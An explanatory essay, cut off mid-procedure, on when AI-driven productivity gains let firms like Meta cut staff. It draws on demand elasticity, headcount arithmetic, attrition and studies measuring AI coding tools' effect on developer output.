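# Why firms can cut staff when productivity outruns the growth of their market, and what the argument assumes about demand

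## The argument and the terms needed to test it

When a firm's staff become more productive, it can produce more with the same number of people or the same amount with fewer. The better choice depends largely on how much more its customers would buy. If output per person grows faster than sales can, the firm will need fewer people, even while sales are rising. This reasoning applies to a bakery as well as a software company. In 2026 investors and programmers applied it to technology companies that had given their staff AI tools, including Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

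Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that the company would let roughly 8,000 people go. A user called Vaslo posted the story on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and a compact version of the argument appeared in the thread, *Meta tells staff it will cut 10% of jobs*. One commenter listed the ways AI leads to job losses and marked the most obvious, making workers unnecessary, as "largely hypothetical right now?" On 24 April another commenter, aurareturn, asked why. If one employee can now do the work of three, aurareturn argued, but Meta's "TAM can't grow 300%", then Meta can cut some employees. (TAM is total addressable market, roughly the most a firm could ever sell in a year.) In other words, the staff may be able to produce more than "what the ad business can grow into", in which case Meta could spend less on them and still grow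 as fast as it had planned. In a later edit, aurareturn added that software development had already reached this point.

Aurareturn's pseudonymous forum comment is only a few sentences long and offers no data. Its figures are also loose, since one person doing the work of three is a rise of 200 percent, not 300. But it does account for how much more a firm could sell, which a better-known version of the argument omits. In March 2026, 24/7 Wall St's *Cramer* (2026) reported that the television host Jim Cramer had asked on air why Meta needs 78,000 people if AI agents can make an employee ten times as productive. The answer depends on how much more Meta could sell.

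For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true of the firm:

1. Output per person has risen. Replies in the thread went straight for this. One commenter objected that nobody had yet demonstrated a tripling; another thought one person doing the work of 1.1 was "almost certainly true". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January 2026 that single employees were starting to finish projects that once took big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026), but that is a remark about some projects. The check is to measure the productivity gain of the whole firm.
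2. The market caps sales. Here the check is to estimate how much more customers buy when the price falls and, for a firm that lives on advertising, how far that business can still grow.
3. The firm needs staff in proportion to its output. Checking this takes some headcount arithmetic, and a look at which employees' work actually rises and falls with sales.
4. The firm prefers savings to extra output. Someone has to compare what the spare people could build with what they cost.

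The conclusion is also only that Meta *can* cut staff. Other people in the thread attribute the layoffs to heavy spending on AI or to overhiring during the pandemic. Either could be the cause of a given round of cuts even if all four premises were true.

### Productivity, markets and prices

Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. Five bakers who turn out 500 loaves a day have a labour productivity of 100 loaves each. Suppose they buy a mixer that halves the time it takes to make dough, but the oven was already full all day. They are now twice as productive at making dough, and the bakery still turns out 500 loaves. Its labour productivity has not moved. (The same gap separates a faster programmer from a more productive company, and it is easy to lose sight of.)

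Meta's output can't be counted like loaves of bread, so a common stand-in for its productivity is revenue divided by headcount. Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026) put the company's average over the past three years at roughly $2.26 million per employee, up from around $1.71 million. This measure is rough because it also rises when advertisers pay more for the same advertisement.

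A firm's addressable market is the yearly sales it could make if it won every customer its products can serve. If a town has 10,000 people who each get six $30 haircuts a year, a hairdresser there has an addressable market of $1.8 million. A hairdresser with sales of $180,000 could triple them by winning customers from other salons, without the town spending more on haircuts. So a market that cannot grow limits a firm's sales only if the firm already has most of that market or cannot win the rest. The safer of aurareturn's two phrasings is therefore the one about what the ad business can grow into.

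How much people buy also depends on the price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If a café cuts the price of a coffee by five percent, from $4.00 to $3.80, and its sales rise by four percent, from 100 cups a day to 104, the elasticity is 0.8.

Demand is elastic when its price elasticity is above one and inelastic when it is below one. If an airline cuts fares on its holiday flights by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more seats, the elasticity is two, and the airline takes in more money despite the lower fares. Table salt is the standard example of inelastic demand. When its price falls by 10 percent, households buy about as much as before, so the shop takes in less money.

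A productivity gain lowers the cost of each unit, and a firm can pass some of the saving on to its customers as a lower price. If demand is elastic enough, the lower price may let the market grow as much as productivity did, even if it couldn't have grown that much at the old price.

### Why demand for workers follows demand for what they make

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), called the demand for something derived when people want it only because it helps to make something else, as a flour mill helps to make bread. The demand for bricks and for the labour of all the building trades is derived in the same way from the demand for houses. Marshall then asked what happens when plasterers become scarce. Their pay can rise as far as the gap between what buyers will pay for a house and what everything else in the house costs. It can rise a long way when plaster has no good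 substitute and the demand for houses is, in Marshall's words, "stiff and inelastic".

Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, worked out the mathematics. One of the rules is that demand for any input is more elastic when demand for the finished product is more elastic. If the firm can buy as much as it likes of its other inputs at an unchanged price, Hicks's formula reduces to

λ = κη + (1 − κ)σ

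Here λ is the percentage increase in the labour employers want when the wage falls by one percent, κ is the share of pay in the cost of the product, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the product. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap labour for machines or materials when their relative prices change.

Suppose pay is half the cost of a house (κ = 0.5) and builders cannot substitute other inputs for workers (σ = 0). If wages fall by ten percent and builders pass on the whole saving, houses become five percent cheaper. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, people buy four percent more houses, so builders want four percent more workers. With an elasticity of three, the same wage cut leads people to buy 15 percent more houses, so builders want 15 percent more workers.

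Hicks was asking about cheaper labour, whereas the question here is about more productive labour. Both reduce the labour cost of each house. But a productivity gain also reduces the number of workers needed to build each house, so builders need more workers only if sales rise by more than enough to offset that reduction. An increase in sales that would add jobs after a wage cut can therefore leave fewer jobs after a productivity gain.

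Optimists about AI and jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount people consume. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the paradox can help an occupation only if demand for its work is price-elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people who do it. In the comment, Aurareturn addresses only demand and assumes that the remaining work still needs people, though fewer of them.

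Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI with over 100 expert contributors, that when workers can produce more, employment or wages can rise if demand for the output grows on an equal or greater scale. When a firm can maintain the same output with fewer workers, it may cut employment or wages if demand does not expand. Neither statement covers the case in which demand grows, but by less than output per person. A firm in that position sells more every year and still needs fewer people. Aurareturn had this case in mind, with the growth targets met and the staff reduced, so pointing out that the company is growing is a poor reply to the argument.

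*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers, and its results suggest how much the elasticity of demand can matter. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, even though demand at that level already counts as elastic. With an elasticity of four it rose by 0.7 points, and with eight by 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The sizes of these effects depend on how the modellers set up the firms and would not carry over to a real company.

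### Doing more with the same people

Many people think the argument is backwards. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and adds $400,000 to revenue. AI tools then double the engineer's output, and the extra work is worth as much as the old. The engineer now adds $800,000 for the same pay, so the firm has more reason to hire another engineer than to let this one go.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been making this case for some time. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the "backlog of ideas" at companies is so high that, with programming automated, "we could hire more software engineers to do more things". Moneywise's *Jensen Huang calls out CEOs laying off workers* reported that when Cramer asked why technology companies kept cutting staff, Huang said their leaders were "out of imagination". Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has a strong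 reason to prefer this account. But Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said much the same in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CEO Expects to Keep Hiring Engineers as AI Advances* (2025) reported that Pichai meant to keep adding engineers at least into 2026, and eWeek quoted his reason, that AI "allows us to do more". Google also depends heavily on advertising, so a cap on the ad business ought to worry Pichai as much as Zuckerberg.

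A commenter in Vaslo's thread made the same point from experience, saying that their software team had always been understaffed but could finally handle its workload with AI.

However, in an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2025), Huang doubted that AI would cause massive job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas". Huang and aurareturn both accept that extra output is worth having only up to a point, but they disagree about how near that point is. In the example above, the conclusion depends on the engineer's extra work being worth as much as the old.

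### Volume work and development work

How reasonable that assumption is depends a good deal on the job. In a restaurant, the number of diners determines the amount of washing-up, so a dishwasher who becomes three times as fast runs out of plates. But a chef who thinks up new dishes can always try another, however many diners there are, and the only question is whether it will be any good.

Volume work rises and falls with sales or use. In a restaurant, this includes washing-up. At a company like Meta, it includes customer support and reviewing users' posts. Development work improves products or adds new ones, and sales do not determine how much of it there is. Inventing new dishes is development work, as is most engineering and design.

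Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, make a similar distinction, but between established products and new ones. A software business that uses AI to answer support tickets already has customers, tickets and standards for a good answer, so the human minutes per ticket can fall as soon as the system works. Someone who uses AI to build a new product also gets cheaper code at once, but then has to find out whether anybody wants the product, make it reliable and win customers. The savings can therefore come quickly, while any new jobs come only after new products succeed. Esposito and Zhang also point out that a firm can adopt a cheaper method for an existing product without immediately selling more of it, so a cap on sales this year may no longer apply in five years.

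For volume work such as reviewing posts, aurareturn's argument is close to arithmetic. If users write the same number of posts and each reviewer gets through three times as many, most of the reviewers have nothing to do. But the edit to the comment claimed the productivity gain for software development, where the size of the market does not by itself determine how many engineers Meta needs. Engineers who work three times as fast give Meta three times as many changes to its apps and advertising system, not three times as many advertisements to sell. Concluding that Meta needs fewer engineers therefore requires the further assumption that it is running short of changes worth paying for.

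That can happen to a single product. In the same thread, a former Microsoft employee described a team of about 40 people that started in 2019. By 2024, about 20 could easily run the service because there were few new features left to add. The rest had moved to other teams at Microsoft, which evidently still had work for them.

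## Calculating how many people a given output needs

To find out how many bakers a shop needs, divide the loaves it sells by what each baker can make:

headcount = output ÷ output per worker

Economists call this an identity, because it follows directly from the definition of labour productivity.

If sales at the bakery with five bakers rise 5 percent, from 500 loaves a day to 525, and each baker's output rises 10 percent, from 100 loaves to 110, the bakery needs 525 ÷ 110 = 4.77 bakers. That is four full-time bakers and one part-time, or 4.5 percent fewer than before. For changes this small, most people estimate headcount growth by subtracting productivity growth from output growth, which here gives 5 − 10 = −5 percent.

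For larger changes it isn't. Write g for the growth of output and p for the growth of output per worker, both as fractions. The new headcount, as a share of the old, is

(1 + g) ÷ (1 + p)

and the change in headcount is therefore

(g − p) ÷ (1 + p)

Subtraction gives only the numerator of that fraction, so it exaggerates the change by a factor of 1 + p. Output grows by 25 percent in every row of the table.

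| Rise in output per worker | Change in headcount by subtraction | Exact change in headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5% | −3.8% |
| 50% | −25% | −16.7% |
| 100% | −75% | −37.5% |
| 200% | −175% | −58.3% |

The last row is a version of aurareturn's tripling, with productivity up 200 percent and output up 25 percent. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a staff cut of 175 percent, which is impossible. The ratio gives 1.25 ÷ 3, or 0.417, so a firm with 1,000 employees would need 417 of them, a fall of 58 percent.

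To keep all 1,000 people busy, the firm would have to raise its output by 200 percent as well. If output rose by 300 percent, as in aurareturn's comment, the firm would need 1,333.

The same arithmetic applies to whole industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), a yearly US release, measures productivity as output per hour, so it gives hours worked instead of headcount, but the two change together as long as the working week stays the same. In 2025 the output of long-distance railroads rose by 2.3 percent and their productivity by 11.3 percent. Subtracting productivity growth from output growth gives an estimated nine percent fall in hours, and the actual fall was eight percent. Software publishers raised output by 12.1 percent and productivity by 12.9 percent, and their hours fell by 0.7 percent. Seven of the 30 service industries in the release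 produced more in 2025 with fewer hours of work.

### Sudden gains and slow ones

Aurareturn doesn't say how long the tripling takes, and the number of people the firm needs depends heavily on that. If output per worker triples over five years, the yearly gain is the fifth root of three, minus one, or 24.6 percent. (Dividing 200 percent by five gives 40 percent, which is too high because each year's gain builds on the last.) If the firm's market grows by 25 percent a year over the same period, its output after five years is 3.05 times its old level. The number of people it needs rises slightly each year, from 1,000 at the start to 1,017 at the end.

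Now suppose that the whole gain arrives in the first year, and that the market still grows by 25 percent a year.

| End of year | People needed, gradual gain | People needed, sudden gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,003 | 417 |
| 2 | 1,007 | 521 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 651 |
| 4 | 1,014 | 814 |
| 5 | 1,017 | 1,017 |

Both firms end up needing the same number of staff. But if the firm with the sudden productivity gain kept all its staff, it would pay for roughly 1,600 person-years of work it did not need, which is more than a year and a half of its payroll. If it cut to 417 people straight away, it would have to hire 600 over the next four years.

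Both growth rates in this example are very high. Across US businesses outside farming, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 12.9 percent gain at software publishers was the largest of any industry in the 2025 release. Software publishers also had the fastest-growing output of the 30 industries between 2019 and 2025, at 10.6 percent a year.

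If the market grows by 10 percent a year and productivity still triples over five years, a firm that starts with 1,000 people needs 537 at the end, a fall of 11.7 percent each year. Spreading out the productivity gain no longer saves the jobs, but it replaces one large cut with five smaller ones, which the firm may be able to make without dismissing anybody.

### From people needed to people dismissed

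Employees regularly leave firms to take other jobs or retire, and this attrition reduces headcount without layoffs. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees will need eight percent fewer, or 920, in a year. If attrition is 10 percent, 900 will remain, and the firm will have to hire 20 people even though it needs 80 fewer than before. A firm has to lay people off only if its need for staff falls faster than they leave.

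How fast employees leave depends on the industry and the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports that about 437,000 people quit in 2025 in the US information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies. That was 1.3 percent of staff in an average month, or roughly 15 percent over the year. Another 0.2 percent a month left through retirement, death, disability or transfer to another site.

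The sector's monthly quit rate averaged 1.8 percent in 2021. By August 2026 it had fallen to 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. The bureau's *Quits estimated rate and level changes between August 2026 and September 2026* shows an estimated change of zero in September. A firm that stopped hiring and lost 1.1 percent of its staff every month would shrink by about 12 percent in a year, compared with almost 20 percent at the 2021 rate.

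At today's rate, the firm that needs 11.7 percent fewer people each year could just about make that cut with a hiring freeze. In 2021 it could have made the same cut and still hired several dozen people.

These are averages for a whole sector, so a calculation for a particular firm should use that firm's own rate. Even a high rate may not help much if the people who leave are ones the firm still needs. A company that needs fewer support staff gains little when its database engineers quit, because it will probably have to replace them. Attrition also tends to fall when a firm most wants it. The bureau treats the quits rate as a gauge of workers' "willingness or ability to leave jobs", and people are less able to leave when other employers aren't hiring either.

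Layoffs and other dismissals in the sector rose from 360,000 in 2021 to 447,000 in 2025, while quits fell from 610,000 to 437,000. The dismissals include people fired for poor work, and the figures don't record employers' reasons.

A firm can also shrink without layoffs by freezing hiring, which means people who would have joined it have to look elsewhere. Someone who counts only layoffs will miss this, and may conclude that productivity has not affected how many staff the firm needs. A better check is to compare headcount at the start and end of the year, and to count how many leavers the firm replaced.

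### Why a firm may wait

A firm that dismisses someone usually pays severance, and if it later needs someone in the same job, it has to find, hire and train a replacement. Suppose an employee costs $200,000 a year, severance would be $60,000, and replacing the employee later would cost $100,000. If the firm never needs the person again, it recovers the severance in under four months. If it does need a replacement, the dismissal costs $160,000 in all, as much as keeping the employee for almost ten months. The firm would do better to keep anyone it expects to need again sooner than that.

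This changes the advice for the firm whose productivity tripled in one year while its market grew by 25 percent a year. It needed 417 people at the end of the first year and 521 at the end of the second. Keeping some of those 104 extra people costs less than dismissing and replacing them.

The firm may also be unsure whether it has spare people. A new tool may work well in a trial but badly in daily use, or sales may pick up. Suppose the firm thinks there is an even chance that it can do without the employee, and expects to know in six months.

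- If it dismisses the employee now, it pays $60,000 in severance for certain and has an even chance of paying another $100,000 for a replacement. The expected cost is $110,000.
- If it waits and the employee turns out to be unnecessary, it has wasted $100,000 in pay and still owes $60,000 in severance. If the employee turns out to be necessary, it has wasted nothing. The expected cost is $80,000.

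Waiting costs less here, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the firm has one person too many. With these costs, dismissing the employee at once is better only if the firm is more than about 62 percent sure it can do without them. The calculation omits the work that would go undone if the firm dismissed someone it needed, which is another reason to wait. Higher severance or a tighter market for skilled staff would raise the threshold, but a firm short of cash might not be able to wait, whatever the odds.

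The speed of the gain matters for the same reasons. If productivity suddenly triples, the firm with 1,000 people needs only 417 by the end of the first year. A hiring freeze at the current quits rate would leave it with 876. The 459 people it doesn't need would cost about $92 million a year, and few firms would pay that to avoid severance of less than $28 million. If the gain is slow, attrition can reduce staff fast enough, so the firm pays no severance and can start hiring again if the gain turns out smaller than it hoped. A firm therefore has good reason to lay people off if the gain is sudden and well established, and otherwise to freeze hiring first.

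### Why the identity predicts nothing by itself

Anyone who uses the identity to plan has to put in what each worker *could* produce, which may be quite different from what the firm records. Suppose again that every employee becomes able to do three times as much, that output grows by 25 percent, and that the firm dismisses nobody. Recorded output per worker then rises by only 25 percent, because the staff have only that much more to do. If the firm now dismisses the 583 people it doesn't need, recorded productivity rises to three times its original level, although nobody has changed how they work. A jump in revenue per employee after a round of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that a new tool caused the jump.

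Software publishing went through something like this after the dot-com boom. FRED, a data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries the official series. Between 2001 and 2004, output per hour rose by 36 percent in *Labor Productivity for Information*, whose figures the bureau has since revised, and hours worked fell by 23 percent in *Hours Worked for Information*. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.77 shows that output grew by only about five percent in three years. This result is consistent with two explanations. Programmers may have become much more productive when their employers had no use for the extra capacity, or the boom may have left firms with more people than they had work for, and productivity rose because the firms let them go.

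The larger limitation is that the identity takes output as given. If productivity triples and output stays flat, the firm needs 67 percent fewer people. If output also triples, it needs the same number, and if output quadruples, it needs a third more. The identity holds in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict which will occur. That requires an estimate of how much customers will buy, which may itself depend on productivity, since a firm with lower costs can cut its prices. The calculation also doesn't apply to development work, because output doesn't determine how much of it there is.

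A forecast of labour needs based on productivity alone can be badly wrong. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by 3.3 percent a year at long-distance railroads and by 9.7 percent a year at software publishers from 1987 to 2025. Hours worked fell by about half at the railroads but rose ninefold at the software publishers, even though productivity grew faster there, because output grew by 1.4 percent a year at the railroads and by 16.2 percent a year at the software publishers.

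## Measuring the productivity gain of the whole firm

The headcount calculation depends on the productivity gain across all of an employee's work. People who say that one person now does the work of three usually mean the gain in a single task. A programmer who writes code three times as fast may still sit through the same meetings and wait for the same approvals.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

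Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. An AI tool triples the engineer's coding speed. The coding now takes 5 hours and 20 minutes and everything else still takes 24 hours, so the engineer finishes a week's work in 29 hours and 20 minutes. In a full week, the engineer can do 36 percent more than before.

If a tool makes a share p of the work k times as fast, output per person rises by a factor of

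1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

The bottom of the fraction is the time a week's work now takes, as a share of the time it used to take. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up part of it. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.733, or 1.36. A firm that wants the same output as before therefore needs 73 percent of its engineers and can cut 27 percent. If the engineers had become three times as fast at everything, it could have cut 67 percent.

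Making the tool faster helps less and less. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the overall gain is 1.56. If coding takes no time, the gain is 1 ÷ (1 − p), or 1.67, and the firm still needs 60 percent of its engineers.

A good estimate of p therefore matters more than a precise k. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper that put coding at between 9 and 61 percent of developers' time, depending on the study. Tripling the speed of coding raises output by 6 percent at the bottom of that range and 69 percent at the top. Even at 61 percent, instant coding would multiply output by only 2.56, so no coding tool could triple these developers' productivity unless it also sped up their other work.

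For the whole firm, p is even smaller. If engineers make up 40 percent of the staff and spend 40 percent of their time on code, coding is 16 percent of the firm's work. Tripling the speed of coding raises the firm's output per person by 12 percent.

p is the share of the working week that an engineer spent on code before the tool arrived. Measuring it afterwards would give too low a figure, because the same engineer then spends only 18 percent of a shorter week on code. The share of a firm's code that AI writes is a different quantity, and it could reach 100 percent at a company whose engineers spend most of their time on other things.

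The formula also leaves out work that the tool creates. If checking the AI's code takes up another 5 percent of the old week, the gain falls from 1.36 to 1 ÷ 0.783, or 1.28.

Another assumption is that engineers can spend the hours they save on the rest of their job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model what happens if they can't, so that code piles up in front of the same amount of reviewing and planning. With unlimited code, output then rises by a factor of at most

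(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage rise in output from one percent more code, and σ, which has to be below one here, measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. From data on software developers, the economists estimate that σ is about 0.25. If θ is 0.4, the limit is 1.19. A firm that gives its engineers a coding tool and leaves everyone's duties as they were may therefore gain much less than Amdahl's law suggests.

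### What experiments and field studies have found

Bengio and colleagues cite a review of studies of individual tasks. AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. These figures correspond to k minus one, so a 30 percent gain means k is 1.3. If that gain applies to 40 percent of someone's work, the person's total output rises by about 10 percent.

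*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and software productivity. The researchers asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, which was mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, which is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on asking staff how much faster they feel.

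The same research organisation, METR (2026), began a second experiment in August 2025. By then, developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a programming task by themselves. Ten of the original developers took part again, and this time they finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI. Another 47 developers were 4 percent faster. Neither result was precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect.

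METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The higher figure fits METR's concern about the missing tasks, but both are far below a tripling.

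The newest measurement comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers there who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that a developer has proposed and the team has accepted. They used the records of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Through the end of April, adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

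The engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain came on top of whatever those had achieved. But they also chose for themselves whether to use the agents, and people who expect a tool to help are more likely to pick it up. The researchers tested for this by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no gain at that date. (They work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.)

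If each extra pull request is worth as much as the old ones, and engineers are 40 percent of the staff, a 24 percent productivity gain for the engineers is an 8 percent gain for the firm.

None of these studies covers the models firms are using at the end of 2026, and newer models seem to bring larger gains. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain in commits, or saved sets of changes, held roughly steady for months in 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The economists attribute the rise to the better model rather than to practice, because the developers had been using the tool all along. The figures above are therefore probably too low for today's tools. A newer model can raise k, but the overall gain can exceed the ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − p) only if the model can do work that people still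 had to do with older ones.

### Why counting code exaggerates the gain

Demirer and colleagues had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, partly to limit the number of undetected AI users in the comparison group. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while the agents write and edit it under the developer's supervision.

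| What the economists counted | Autocomplete, 2022 | Supervised agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% |

With agents, developers changed more than eight times as much code and released 20 percent more software. The gain measured in lines of code is 37 times the gain measured in releases. Even the smaller figures may be slightly too high, because people often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23 percent more commits.

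Releasing more software does not necessarily increase its use either. Developers published more new apps overall on the four software marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

Anthropic's own figures are higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), which describes the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

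If the amount of code measured output, the company's engineers would have become more than five times as productive between spring and summer, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing. But when Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, at a time when the code count had risen eightfold. People tend to overestimate their own gains, so the true figure may well be lower.

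The formula helps explain the gap. If engineers spend 40 percent of their time on code, writing it eight times as fast raises their output by 54 percent, and writing it 45 times as fast raises it by 64 percent, so most of the difference between the two code counts adds very little output.

Lines of code were an awkward measure long before AI, since an engineer can improve a product by replacing 1,000 tangled lines with 200 clear ones. An agent that writes 1,000 lines where 200 would do makes extra work for whoever maintains them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with agents, in which only 44 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. A manager who sees a 45-fold rise in code should therefore ask what customers received that they didn't have before. The same question applies to the code figures that Meta gives for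 its own engineers.

### Whether deciding and checking will stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think there is a lasting reason why faster coding has so little effect. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility if it fails. AI has sped up the building. The other two parts require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers, and someone has to be accountable for the outcome.

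They expect this to last even as models improve. Once AI can make a kind of decision well, every competitor can delegate it too, so firms gain an advantage only from the harder decisions that remain. As for checking, they argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, whatever the technology can do.

The GitHub results support their account of the present. They compare the eightfold rise in code with a 30 percent rise in releases, which is the combined gain from autocomplete and agents. The matching figure for supervised agents is 20 percent, which strengthens their case. Workplace data from Faros AI also support their account. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the company's records on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but bugs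 per developer, incidents per pull request and the time spent on reviews had all grown several times faster than those gains.

Their prediction is much less secure. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" which people do because AI isn't good at them yet. Better models could remove those bottlenecks without anyone giving up control. Agents already do more than write code. The autonomous agents that Demirer and colleagues studied prepared whole pull requests and raised the number a developer produced by 72 percent.

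More recent results from Anthropic also cover decisions about what work to do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under one percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. People also still supervised the work, so the company was some way from running itself. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that deciding what to do next will remain hard to automate however capable the models become.

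Accountability may keep people checking the AI's work even after it rarely makes mistakes. A bank, for example, can insist that a person approve each change to its payment system. But the approval could take five minutes where it used to take a day. Headcount depends on how many hours the checking takes, and a legal duty to have someone check does not set that number.

For now, it seems sensible to assume that AI has not sped up deciding and checking unless the firm has measured otherwise, and to revisit that assumption with each new generation of models. If AI sped up 70 percent of an engineer's work threefold instead of 40 percent, the productivity gain would rise from a factor of 1.36 to 1.88, and the staff cut possible at constant output would rise from 27 percent to 47 percent.

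### Why revenue per employee cannot settle the matter

Investors without access to a firm's internal data often use revenue per employee to measure its productivity, even though this ratio rises whenever the firm cuts staff and sales hold steady.

The jump in measured productivity after a staff cut can be badly misleading when the cut falls on development work, because this year's sales come mostly from products that staff built in earlier years. A firm could dismiss half of its product developers and look far more productive until customers noticed that it was releasing fewer new products.

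Higher prices raise the figure too, and so do two other changes:

- The firm hands its customer support to a contractor. The same people may be answering the same questions, but they no longer count as employees.
- It buys more machines. Some of the extra revenue then pays for equipment, and dividing all of it by headcount credits the staff with what the machines produce.

Spending on machines matters a great deal at companies that run AI. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, calculated from Anthropic's filing that revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times the company's spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, an increase that revenue per employee would not reflect.

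A better measure is sales at constant prices minus what the firm buys from other companies, divided by hours worked. This corrects for price rises and the use of contractors. It still counts the work of the firm's own machines as the staff's, and it can't separate the effect of a new tool from that of a better product or a weaker competitor. To isolate the tool's effect, the firm has to compare people who have the tool with similar people who don't.

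### Subtracting the cost of the tools

AI tools cost money, and the firm has to set this against what it saves on pay. If output per person rises by a factor of G, an employee costs w a year, and the tools cost c per employee, then output per dollar rises by a factor of

G × w ÷ (w + c)

If the engineer whose output rose by 36 percent costs $200,000 a year and the tools cost another $20,000, output per dollar rises by 24 percent. If the tools cost about $73,000, output per dollar doesn't rise at all. The firm would still need 27 percent fewer engineers for the same output, but the cost of the tools would cancel the savings from dismissing them.

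For most office workers, the tools are cheap. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that companies pay an average of under $75 a month for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for non-coding work. That is less than $900 a year, or under half a percent of the cost of a $200,000 employee.

Coding agents can cost far more than a subscription. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune story about a Meta employee who averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies charge by the million tokens. At $5 a million, that usage could have cost more than $1.4 million. This case is extreme, but it shows why a firm should calculate its costs from its actual bills rather than from subscription prices.

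Prices per task are falling, and Rijo's headline refers to a 40 percent drop from one Claude model to the next, but a firm's total bill may not fall. If engineers respond to a drop of that size by giving the agents twice as many tasks, spending rises by 20 percent. A firm that runs AI in its own data centres also has to count the tools' share of its computing costs, which will not appear on any invoice.

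### A procedure for estimating the net gain

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each cost $200,000 a year. There are 400 engineers, 200 people in customer support and 400 others.

1. Find out how each group spent its time before the tools arrived, from calendars, work logs or a few weeks of diaries. Say the engineers spent 40 percent of their time writing code, and the support staff spent 70 percent answering customers.
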